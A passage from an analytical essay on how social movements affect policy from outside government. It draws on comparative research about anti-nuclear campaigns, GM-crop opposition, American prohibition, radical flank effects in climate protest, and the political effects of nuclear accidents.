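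- The other side gives something up. If opponents can support the agreement and then carry on as before, as the House members who voted for the MX did, the movement has probably got very little.
- The words keep their meaning. The German Greens accepted a slower phase-out, but it was still a phase-out. Jackson and Warner used the word "freeze" for a plan that allowed a build-up first.
- The movement can afford to leave. The Greens in Hesse risked their only ministry over the plutonium plant, and the party survived losing it. A group that depends on the government for money, or has no active members left outside, cannot make that threat, and officials will know it.

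## What movements have won without holding office

A movement that stays out of government avoids most of these problems, but it has to rely on people it does not control. Opponents of nuclear power were in this position in most rich democracies during the 1970s. They used much the same arguments and tactics everywhere, with very different results. France built most of the reactors it planned, while Denmark built no nuclear power stations.

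### Kitschelt's four countries

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He tried to explain their different results by the political opportunity structure each faced. By his criteria, a state is open to challengers if it has several competing parties, a legislature that can oppose the government, and ways for new groups to reach officials. It can carry out policy if authority is centralised, the government controls the relevant industry, and courts rarely interfere.

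| Country | Open to challengers? | Able to carry out policy? | Main strategy | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Party politics, petitions and a referendum | A new policy, with a limit on reactors and a closing date |
| United States | Yes | No | Licensing hearings, lawsuits and lobbying | Long delays and cancelled orders, but no national decision against nuclear power |
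| France | No | Yes | Demonstrations and site occupations | The programme went ahead with few changes |
| West Germany | No | No | Occupations and demonstrations, along with lawsuits | Stalemate over new reactors, and a new Green party |

On this account, openness mainly affects which tactics a movement chooses. Many American opponents argued against reactors at licensing hearings because they could, while French opponents had few such chances and occupied building sites. Kitschelt adds that student protest in the late 1960s had followed the same pattern and was more militant in France and West Germany than in the other two countries. The state's ability to carry out policy then affects what the tactics achieve. A government that controls the power company and the licensing process can keep building reactors. If it controls neither, opponents who cannot change the policy may still be able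 to delay it.

Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compares lawsuits against nuclear plants in France and West Germany. French groups sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and almost always lost. France had no atomic energy law, only regulations and decrees, so judges could rule on little except procedural mistakes. German law required every precaution that science and technology allowed, which gave judges far more to rule on, and in 1977 they suspended construction at four sites. Few such victories lasted. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that appeal courts in West Germany and the United States had never permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But the delays were expensive. An estimate that Kolb cites put the cost of German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 without the court-ordered delays and changes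 in safety requirements. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than forecasters had expected, and utilities cancelled many of the reactors they had postponed.

### Problems with the theory

Kitschelt's categories are hard to apply consistently. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, objects that they mix up lasting institutions with the current balance of power. Looking at institutions alone, he classifies West Germany as fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts, while Kitschelt classified it as closed. If two specialists can disagree this much about the same country, the classification cannot explain much by itself. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, calls the concept too simplistic to explain the range of groups and tactics in the United States, France and West Germany. Goldstone (2004) would drop the checklist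 of opportunities and study a movement's relations with the officials, allies, opponents and publics around it.

Kriesi also distinguishes blocking a plan from winning a new policy. A fragmented state with strong courts offers many places to block a plan, but its fragmentation also makes it hard for the government to deliver a programme, even one it has accepted. A centralised state can deliver more, but is also better able to refuse a movement's demands. An outsider strategy should therefore suit people who want to stop a reactor better than people who want the state to replace one.

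Kolb tested the theory on eighteen countries, using the period before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. For each country he estimated the share of planned reactors that never ran or had to shut down. Opponents did better where they were trying to prevent a country's first nuclear plant, where political leaders disagreed about nuclear power, where public opinion was hostile, and where the population was small. Neither the strength of the movement nor the openness of the state made a clear difference. But when Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents had been fighting the introduction of nuclear power, openness did matter and population no longer did. Kolb argues that a government with no reactors loses little by giving way. Once it has spent money on building them, opponents usually have to obstruct the programme, for which they need courts, regional governments or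 referendums.

The samples are small, and several of the favourable conditions occurred in the same countries, so their effects are hard to separate. Kolb's measure also counts reactors that utilities dropped for economic reasons before they were built as movement successes. Disagreement among leaders may be part of a movement's success as much as a cause of it, since a party that turns against reactors has already made a concession to the movement. Kolb writes in *Protest and Opportunities* that, after two decades of research, "we only know for sure that some political opportunities matter sometimes".

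### Does protest itself change policy?

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, studied environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States between 1975 and 1995. Giugni's earlier statistical analysis of the same movements had found that protest had more effect when it coincided with strong allies in parliament, a favourable public, or both. Giugni and Yamasaki checked this with another method. They identified 30 periods of unusually high or low protest and rated public support and parliamentary allies as strong or weak in each. They then looked for combinations that preceded a policy change, allowing two years for environmental and military policy and five for nuclear power.

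They conclude that protest alone was never enough. A simple count of their cases is even less flattering to protest:

| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 |
| Anti-nuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Policy changed about as often after periods of little protest as after periods of heavy protest. This does not show that protest is useless, because people tend to protest when policy is going against them. Peace movements were most active during the arms build-up of the early 1980s, and some of the later cuts in military spending owed more to the end of the Cold War than to demonstrations.

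The claim that protest never works alone is also shaky, because it depends on the threshold for strong public support. When Giugni and Yamasaki compared the three movements, they counted public support for environmental spending as strong only if it reached 63 per cent. By that standard, Swiss policy changed after the protests of 1985–86, and American policy after those of 1987–90, with neither strong public support nor strong allies. When they compared the three countries, they used lower thresholds, so the same two periods, with 54 and 58 per cent support, counted as having strong public support. They warn that small changes in measurement can change their results.

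The two anti-nuclear successes, in Italy and Switzerland, came about in different ways. In Italy, protest surged after Chernobyl, while nearly all the parties still supported nuclear power. Most of them soon changed sides, and a referendum in 1987 led to a moratorium. In Switzerland, the movement was past its peak by the late 1980s, but parties sympathetic to it held about a quarter of the seats in parliament, and a referendum was coming. Voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990. Of the three conditions, only strong public opposition to nuclear power was present in both countries.

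### Denmark and Austria

Denmark's main anti-nuclear group, the Organisation for Information about Atomic Power (OOA), belonged to no party. It formed in 1974, after an electricity company announced plans for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The large parties supported the plan, and at first only two small left-wing parties backed OOA's call for a public debate before any decision. Members of parliament could agree to this demand without opposing nuclear power. Parliament postponed the decision and set up an information campaign. Kolb recounts that in August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from opinion polls how strong the opposition was. He declared that Denmark could introduce nuclear power only with broad public support, and the plan stopped.

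In March 1985 parliament told the government to plan the country's energy supply without nuclear power. The Conservative-led minority coalition disagreed, but it lost because the Social Liberals, who supported it on the economy, voted with the left on energy. OOA had been free to work with all of these parties. If it had run its own candidates, it would have competed with its allies for votes.

The victory did voters no visible harm, since Denmark had no nuclear power stations to close. As in Germany, the less visible harm was coal smoke, because Denmark burned coal for almost all of its electricity in the mid-1980s. Voters could not remove OOA over the smoke, because it held no office.

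Austrian opponents had a harder task because by 1978 the Zwentendorf plant on the Danube was finished and needed only permission to start. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum that he expected to win. On 5 November, 50.47 per cent of voters said no. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so the reactor would have been approved if about 15,000 of those voters had switched sides.

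Kolb regards the result as something of an accident. The conservative People's Party took no official position, but its chairman and most of its leaders argued for a no vote, and he thinks the movement would have lost without them. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no that was unrelated to reactors. This is a fair account of the margin, but opponents first had to make the plant controversial enough for Kreisky to want a referendum.

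Parliament banned nuclear power stations the next month, and Zwentendorf never opened. Kreisky did not resign, and in May 1979 his party won its largest majority yet. The referendum had let Social Democrats reject the reactor without rejecting their government, which they could not have done in an election between pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear parties. The costs of the decision, including a finished plant that would never earn money, fell to a government that had campaigned for the opposite result, so the movement did not have to explain them at the next election.

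### Modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified crops got results from supermarkets before they got any from the European Union. The first large shipments of modified soya from the United States arrived in 1996, after British ministers admitted in March that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The disease made official assurances about food much harder to believe, although it had no connection with modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

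Environmental groups, consumer organisations and some farmers campaigned together, often staging small, theatrical protests that attracted cameras. The British chain Iceland promised in 1998 to remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand food, and within about a year the other large chains had made similar promises. This was an easy concession because modified soya saved shoppers very little money and did not taste better, and once one chain had dropped it, the others risked looking careless. Monsanto, the leading seed company, spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, to little effect. Tony Blair's government favoured the technology and contained no Greens, so the campaign had no help from British ministers in persuading the supermarkets.

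Governments were also under pressure. Austria and Luxembourg banned a genetically modified maize in 1997, although the EU had approved it. In June 1999, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The EU approved no more modified crops until 2004.

Two of these five ministers, Dominique Voynet of France and Edo Ronchi of Italy, came from green parties. The five governments had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to deny a proposal its majority. France and Italy supplied 20 of the 30, so the other three could not have blocked a proposal on their own. Jürgen Trittin, a German Green, chaired the meeting, but Germany joined a separate group that made a milder declaration.

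The Greens probably made the moratorium come sooner and last longer, but they are less likely to have been its main cause, given how far public opinion and the supermarkets had already moved. The block formally depended on two governments with Green environment ministers. However, ministers from other parties took the same position in Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and Austria and Luxembourg had acted in 1997 without any Greens in office. Public opinion might have pushed France and Italy the same way under different ministers. The European Commission could also have approved crops when the Council was deadlocked, as it had done with the maize, but chose not to.

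By 2018, European farmers were growing about 100,000 hectares of genetically modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The campaign against modified crops was much less successful with animal feed. European livestock still eat large amounts of imported modified soya, and shops do not have to label the meat and milk from these animals.

### A party and a pressure group against alcohol

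The American campaign against alcohol allows a fairly direct comparison, because a party and a pressure group pursued nearly the same aim. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, never won much more than 2 per cent of the presidential vote, and it tended to hurt the party friendlier to its cause. In 1884 it took about 25,000 votes in New York, many of them probably from Republicans. The Republicans lost the state by little more than 1,000 votes, and with it the presidency.

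The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, ran no candidates. It raised money and organised voters through Protestant churches, and it backed whichever Republican or Democrat would vote against alcohol, even if he drank.

Suppose Republicans would normally win a district by 5,200 votes to 4,800, and 300 Republican voters care most about prohibition. If those 300 vote for the Prohibition Party, the Republican still wins, by 4,900 to 4,800. If they vote for a Democrat who has promised to ban saloons, the Democrat wins by 5,100 to 4,900. Each voter who switches to the other main party changes the margin by two votes, while each who leaves for a third party changes it by one. Either candidate can win these voters by promising to ban saloons, so the threat of switching puts pressure on both.

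In 1905 the Anti-Saloon League campaigned against Ohio's governor, Myron Herrick, after he weakened a bill that would let neighbourhoods vote to close their saloons. Herrick lost, although other Republicans on the statewide ballot won. The League went on to win local bans, then state laws, and from 1913 it campaigned for a prohibition amendment to the US Constitution. Congress passed the amendment in December 1917, a year after the Prohibition Party's presidential candidate had received just over 1 per cent of the vote. The states ratified it in January 1919.

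The League had help. A federal income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on alcohol duties, which had provided roughly a third of its revenue. The First World War made it easy to attack brewers with German names and to argue for saving grain. The Prohibition Party had also kept prohibition in public debate for a generation. Still, the League's method clearly worked better than the party's, at least for a demand that politicians in both main parties could accept.

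### Who took the blame for Prohibition?

National prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Prohibition also brought smuggling, gang violence, poisonous liquor, crowded courts and lost taxes. If staying out of office protects a movement from blame, the Anti-Saloon League should have escaped blame for these problems.

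The Anti-Saloon League had spent twenty years advertising its power over politicians, so it could hardly deny responsibility for Prohibition. Donations fell during the 1920s, and by 1932 it could no longer frighten Congress. When the states elected delegates to decide on repeal in 1933, about 73 per cent of voters chose supporters of repeal. No serious campaign for national prohibition has followed. Although the League had never governed, its cause suffered the kind of lasting damage that Kaczynski expected a party in office to cause.

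Some of the politicians responsible for Prohibition did better than the League. Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who sponsored the amendment, kept his seat until he died in 1941. Andrew Volstead, whose name was on the law that enforced it, lost his House seat in 1922, but to another supporter of Prohibition. Unlike the League, which worked only on alcohol, officeholders could run on their records on other subjects, and they could change their minds about alcohol, as many members of Congress did.

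The Depression complicates the test because, by 1932, repeal promised jobs and tax revenue to a country that badly needed both, and the Republicans were going to lose whatever they said about alcohol. The League had also compromised its neutrality in 1928, when its leaders campaigned against the Democratic candidate, Al Smith, who opposed Prohibition. This left it close to President Herbert Hoover just before the economy collapsed.

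Staying outside government may still have delayed the repeal of Prohibition. The ban lasted almost fourteen years and through three presidential elections, partly because both main parties had voted for it and an amendment is very hard to repeal. A Prohibition Party that governed alone could have lost all its gains at its first election defeat. Some restrictions outlived the amendment because repeal let each state decide for itself. Mississippi kept its ban until 1966.

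### Depending on other people

Outsiders can draft a law, but they cannot decide what ends up in it. Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief lobbyist, helped to write the enforcement act and had enough influence in Congress to get most of what he wanted. The act banned drinks with as little as 0.5 per cent alcohol, which surprised people who had supported the amendment thinking they could keep their beer. Few movements have as much influence over a law's wording as Wheeler did. The European campaigners wanted modified crops kept out, but the rules that EU governments and the European Parliament adopted in 2001 and 2003 gave consumers labels and opened a way for approvals to resume.

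Running a policy from outside government is harder still. The League could not hire, train or dismiss the people who enforced Prohibition. The Treasury started with about 1,500 agents for the whole country, and Congress gave out many of the jobs as political favours, which the League had accepted to win votes for the law. Many agents took bribes, and the scandals made the ban look more foolish. A cabinet member committed to the cause might have chosen better people, though Congress would still have set the budget.

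Allies can also lose interest once they have won. Many French opponents of nuclear power had put their hopes in the Socialists, who came to office under François Mitterrand in 1981. Kolb records that the new government cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was strongest, but reduced the overall programme only slightly, and did so mainly because it expected excess capacity. It also allowed local referendums on new plants, but Kitschelt points out that regional bodies could overrule them. The movement had no ministers who could threaten to resign, and it could not mobilise large protests after violent clashes at Malville in 1977 had cost it public support.

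Movements need to keep defending even a secure victory. OOA, the Danish anti-nuclear group, dissolved in 2000, after Sweden closed the first of the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. When the Danish government announced in May 2025 that it would study the case for new kinds of reactor, opponents had to organise without the group that had won the original decision.

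## Combining outside pressure with allies inside

OOA and the Anti-Saloon League stayed out of government but won with the help of politicians. OOA had the votes of the Social Liberals, and the League had politicians in both main parties who feared it. Many activists conclude that a movement can use both outsider and insider strategies. Protesters make a demand uncomfortable to ignore, and allies in parliament or a ministry turn it into rules.

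Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, argues that combining protest with party politics is normal in democracies. Goldstone thinks the two usually grow together because each does something the other cannot, although many scholars had expected groups to give up protest once they gained the vote and a party to vote for. People can protest between elections, and can march about a single reactor, whereas a vote goes to a party's whole programme. Protest can also hold a new government to its promises, or draw attention to an issue that helps one party at the next election. People who protest are more likely than others to vote. In Eastern Europe after communism, Poland and East Germany had more party activity than Hungary and Slovakia, and also more protest.

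This shows that protest and party politics occur together, but not that combining them helps movements win more. A large, energetic movement will do more of both, and may win because of its size. Combining them also seems to require compatible demands, separate reputations, and insiders who can deliver.

The British group Just Stop Oil came close to having all of these. It began protesting in 2022 with one main demand, that the government license no new oil and gas projects. Its members blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to issue no new licences, and then won the election. A party could adopt this demand without accepting the activists' other beliefs. Keir Starmer had repeatedly condemned their protests, so voters who hated the roadblocks had little reason to blame Labour for them. In March 2025 the group said it would end its protests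 because its demand had become government policy. Older environmental groups had wanted the same thing, so Just Stop Oil may not deserve much of the credit. In July 2024 a court jailed five of its members for four or five years for planning a motorway blockade, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences.

Allies inside government need the power to act as well as sympathy for the movement. Goldstone uses Heidi Swarts's comparison of two church-based movements in American cities, which held similar large, peaceful meetings. The St. Louis movement wanted to limit urban sprawl and had strong allies in the city government, but the suburbs had their own governments, which refused to cooperate. The San Jose movement wanted money for education and faced a hostile but centralised city government. It won funding for a pilot project, which proved so popular that the city expanded it. Sprawl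 is probably a harder problem than a school budget, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an ally who controls only one of many local governments can't do much about a problem that spans several of them.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Most movements include some people who will go further than the rest. Their effect on the moderates is called the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates gain because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they lose because the public judges the whole movement by its most extreme members.

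*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that looked for both effects. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted kinder farms, and others that it wanted nobody to eat animals. Its tactics were also described as either moderate (marches and teach-ins) or radical (blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers). Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

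Support for the second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among the others. In a similar experiment on climate groups with 1,656 people, the averages were 73 and 69 on a 100-point scale. Participants who had read about radical tactics thought the peaceful group less radical and identified with it more. Radical aims made almost no difference, and Republicans and Democrats reacted alike.

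These gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times what the peaceful group gained. So the effect is useful only if the peaceful group is the one that needs public support. The design also favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession and saw no hostile press coverage claiming that the groups were the same.

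Evidence from a real campaign is less controlled. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 British adults before and after the protests. Markus Ostarek and co-authors reported in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

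The COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight and could have raised support for any environmental group. The figures suggest that something other than awareness of Just Stop Oil did contribute to the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Even if that association was entirely causal, it would account for a rise of only about 0.02 points, a third of the actual 0.06-point increase. Support for climate policies also rose, but by no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

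The preprint *They're going too far* describes an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults in which a moderate climate group gained from having radicals beside it only when it distanced itself from their actions. It gained nothing when it endorsed them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain for moderates in a French experiment with 8,001 people. A positive flank effect is therefore possible, but a movement can't rely on it.

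### Winning attention and losing support

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who worked on the flank experiments, had earlier published much more discouraging results with Chloe Kovacheff. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less after learning that its members had taken actions such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five of the six, people also became less supportive of the movement's cause. This creates a dilemma for activists because the same tactics are good at attracting attention and putting pressure on institutions.

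Even people who might be expected to sympathise reacted badly. Conservatives became less sympathetic to anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Activists may not expect this reaction. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally thought these would increase public support.

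The two sets of experiments are compatible because one measured support for the people blocking the road and the other measured support for a separate group that had not blocked it. A roadblock can reduce support for the first group while making the second look better. The flank experiments also found reduced support for the people blocking the road.

The studies disagree about whether extreme protests reduce support for the cause. The French participants became less willing to support climate policies, and the fall was larger when the protest they had read about was more extreme. But in *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), Germans who read about a road blockade disliked the action without significantly changing their minds about the demands. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and two-thirds were men. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical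 climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. The French sample was several times larger than any of these, so it could have revealed a fall that the others were too small to detect. Extreme tactics probably harm the cause somewhat, but much less than they harm the activists.

Whether the attention from a disruptive protest is worth the drawbacks depends on how well known the issue already is. In the YouGov survey, 87 per cent of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the M25 protests began, and nearly everybody had heard of climate change. A movement with an unfamiliar issue has more to gain from a disruptive protest, and it can change tactics once people know what it wants.

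Research on flank effects, the ways radicals help or harm a movement's moderates, points in both directions. But a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concludes that harm is more likely when the radicals are violent. In the American climate experiment, the moderates gained even though the radicals threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. However, those moderates were fictional, so they didn't face office searches or questions on television about whether they knew the stone-throwers. The press can treat even a nonviolent group as criminal. Climate Matters also describes a study of German news coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. The study found that the coverage was mostly about extremism and crime, while journalists wrote more about the demands of Fridays for Future, which is best known for school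 strikes.

The effect of violence depends partly on who commits it. Goldstone discusses Joseph Luders's research on how southern American states handled civil rights protests. Alabama and Mississippi let police and private citizens attack peaceful protesters, and the resulting outrage brought federal intervention. South Carolina's government restrained both sides, which may have held the movement back for longer. Violence by opponents doesn't always produce sympathy, though. Joly and colleagues also tested a version of their story in which a driver attacked the people blocking the road, and readers reacted no differently.

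### Seats without ministries

A movement can also put its own people in parliament and leave them in opposition. The Dutch Party for the Animals, founded in 2002, wants to end intensive livestock farming. A Dutch party needs only about 0.67 per cent of the national vote to win a seat, and in 2006 the Party for the Animals won two of the 150 seats in the lower house. Its first leader, Marianne Thieme, compared it to the pacemaker in a marathon, who makes the other runners go faster. The party reached six seats in 2021 and has held three since 2023. It has joined some city governments, including Groningen's in 2022, but never a national one.

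Its two members could sometimes persuade a large majority. In June 2011 the lower house voted by 116 to 30 for Thieme's bill to ban slaughter without stunning. Jewish and Muslim organisations objected that it would restrict their religious freedom, and the Senate rejected it a year later. The government instead agreed with slaughterhouses and religious groups that butchers would stun any animal still conscious after 40 seconds. In 2021 parliament adopted another of the party's proposals, to stop farmers from hurting animals to fit them to their housing. Ministers considered it unworkable, and parliament replaced it in 2024 with a plan that gives farmers until 2040. In both cases the party secured a decision on an issue that others might have left alone, but it did not set the final terms.

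The party seems to have had more influence over what parliament discusses. Simon Otjes, a Dutch political scientist, found that other parties paid more attention to animals after it entered parliament. But the greatest pressure on Dutch livestock farming came from a court case about nitrogen pollution, which environmental groups won in 2019. The ruling forced the government to consider large cuts in the number of animals. Farmers protested, and a new farmers' party came first in the provincial elections of 2023.

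Swedish local councils provide better evidence on whether small parties move policy. In a 2014 paper, the economist Olle Folke compared councils where a party had narrowly won an extra seat with councils where it had narrowly missed one. Such narrow results are largely luck, so later differences in policy are probably due to the seat. Folke found that seats had large effects on environmental and immigration policy but not on tax rates. This is encouraging for a party with one main issue, since larger parties may give way on a subject they care less about in return for support on the budget. But an extra seat can also help a party join the governing majority, so the effect may not come entirely from parties in opposition.

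In a 2016 study of election manifestos in Western Europe, the political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi found that mainstream parties moved towards radical right parties on immigration when those parties did well, but gave the environment less emphasis when green parties did well. He argues that this is because voters trusted the Greens most on the environment, so a larger party that talked about it would only remind people of a competitor.

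Folke and Abou-Chadi could both be right, because a large party may say less about the environment in its manifesto and still support environmental policy afterwards in exchange for a small party's votes. The risk for the movement is that progress on its issue then depends on how often larger parties need those votes. Most voters support one of the larger parties, and they will hear less about the issue from politicians they trust. A movement whose supporters already belong to several parties might lose more by founding its own party than it gains from a few seats. This does not seem to have happened in the Netherlands, where other parties responded by paying more attention to the issue.

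### When the division of labour breaks down

An official who makes a concession usually wants the protests to stop. Insiders who cannot promise this have less to offer, and the official may decide to wait. If they can promise it, opponents will say the insiders were behind the protests all along, and the insiders will lose the separate reputations that protected them. Just Stop Oil partly avoided this problem by announcing its demand in advance, so any government could see what would satisfy the group without negotiating. A movement with a long or changing list of demands would find this much harder.

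Moderates who denounce the radicals may look better to the public, as the Austrian experiment suggests, but the radicals are risking prison and may feel betrayed. They may then treat the moderates' compromises as co-optation and protest against the moderates too. Groups campaigning over AI have also quarrelled about tactics.

Political allies can also withdraw their support. Goldstone cites Diarmuid Maguire's research on Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which grew while the Labour Party supported it and lost any chance of success once Labour turned against it. Labour promised to give up Britain's nuclear weapons at the 1983 and 1987 elections and lost both, though the party had also split and the economy was recovering by 1987. It dropped the policy in 1989. The campaign could still organise marches, but no other party that shared its aim had a realistic chance of governing.

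## Whether to seek power before or after a visible failure

Movements gain and lose political allies as public worry rises and falls, so they also have to decide when to seek power. Kaczynski advised waiting until people blame hardship on the technology itself. A movement with much narrower aims might reach the same conclusion, because after a disaster voters can weigh the drawbacks of a restriction against harm they have seen. But waiting makes sense only if the disaster comes while governments can still restrict the technology.

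### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), a British scholar of technology policy, explained why power sought after a visible failure might come too late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment, which is much the same as lock-in.

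He thought electricity planning made entrenchment worse. Planners feared shortages, so they forecast high demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse cheaply, rather than better predictions of harm. He preferred technologies with small units, short building times and low fixed costs, and he wanted alternatives kept available. A movement could campaign for these things before any disaster. Fälldin's waste law worked a little like this, since it made companies solve the waste problem before they could load fuel. But small, flexible systems lose economies of scale. A movement also first needs to know how the people affected by a technology would get any influence over it, and Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain this.

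Regulators can sometimes escape the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of American regulation and finds many cases where late control succeeded. Governments cleaned up cars, for example, after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. Early control is also possible when a new technology does a familiar kind of harm, such as emitting a known pollutant. But the article counts late control as a success only where the harm is gradual and reversible.

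### Three nuclear accidents

A focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem, can break a political deadlock. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill liability law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed one in August 1990. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, which often fought over whether to widen the issue or contain it.

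Getting an issue discussed is not the same as getting a policy. The three best-known reactor accidents had very different results from country to country:

| Country | After Three Mile Island (1979) | After Chernobyl (1986) | After Fukushima (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A referendum, then a 2010 deadline | Closing dates for two reactors, soon abandoned | No change of course |
| Germany | Lower Saxony gave up a reprocessing plant at Gorleben | The Social Democrats, in opposition, adopted a ten-year phase-out | A final closing date of 2022 |
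| Italy | The programme continued | A referendum, then the end of nuclear power | A second referendum blocked a revival |
| Switzerland | Stricter licensing, already in preparation | A ten-year moratorium in 1990 | A ban on new reactors |
| France | The programme continued | The programme continued | A plan to reduce the nuclear share of electricity, later dropped |
| United States | Stricter safety rules and more cancelled orders | Little change | Safety upgrades, but approval of new reactors in 2012 |

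The size of the political reaction had little to do with the number of deaths. Sweden reacted most strongly to Three Mile Island, for which *Social Control of Technological Risks* projects no deaths. It puts Chernobyl's eventual toll at about 4,000 and estimates that American coal power was killing 13,200 people a year in 2010. Coal smoke kills people every day without a dramatic accident, so a movement against coal that waited for one might have waited through hundreds of thousands of deaths.

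Japan is a difficult case for the advice to wait. In September 2012 the governing Democratic Party announced that it aimed to end nuclear power during the 2030s, which many voters said they wanted. In the December election it won 57 seats in the lower house, down from 308 in 2009. The Liberal Democrats, who had promoted nuclear power for decades, won 294, and a new party whose main cause was abolishing nuclear power won nine. Voters were also angry about a planned tax rise, and several parties competed for the anti-nuclear vote. The Democrats had also been in office when the tsunami hit, and many people blamed them for their handling of the disaster. This partly supports Kaczynski, since a movement party that is governing when a disaster happens may be blamed for it. But the disaster did not bring an anti-nuclear government to power.

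### Why the same accident had different effects

Chernobyl is a good test because the fallout reached much of Europe within days. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used newspaper reports to count protests in West Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands. Protest surged in West Germany, and Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. France had slightly more protests than before but hardly any more protesters, and protest in the Netherlands did not change.

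Differences in radiation explain at most part of this. France and the Netherlands received lower average doses than the other two countries, but levels varied enormously within each country and reached 400 times normal in parts of France. Germans held mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, in a region that got little fallout. Other Germans protested in Saarbrücken against the French plant at Cattenom, though the French themselves did not protest against it.

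When the Chernobyl accident happened, the West German anti-nuclear movement was already mobilized against a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The Social Democrats had opposed the plant since 1984. After the accident, the federal government insisted that there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables. In France, officials said similar lettuce was harmless, and no major French party contradicted them.

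Governments did not change policy more where protests were larger, however. The Dutch were due to vote within weeks, and their government quickly postponed a decision on two new nuclear stations. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed, yet the Netherlands never built those stations. The Swiss government postponed its most controversial reactor, at Kaiseraugst, that October, and the project never went ahead. The West German government faced far bigger crowds but kept building at Wackersdorf until the power companies abandoned the project in 1989. An accident therefore seems most likely to change policy when a decision is pending and the government can easily back down. Organised protest is useful mainly when the government refuses to back down.

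Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion with what had become of each country's nuclear plans. The opinion figures are the percentage who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile:

| Country | Share of 1974 plan achieved by 1988 | Opinion balance, 1978 | Opinion balance, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0% | −3 | +49 |
| Italy | 0% | −24 | +46 |
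| Netherlands | 11% | +26 | +27 |
| United Kingdom | 44% | −32 | +1 |
| Germany | 72% | +11 | +19 |
| Switzerland | 84% | −2 | +10 |
| France | 103% | +2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 132% | +12 | +6 |

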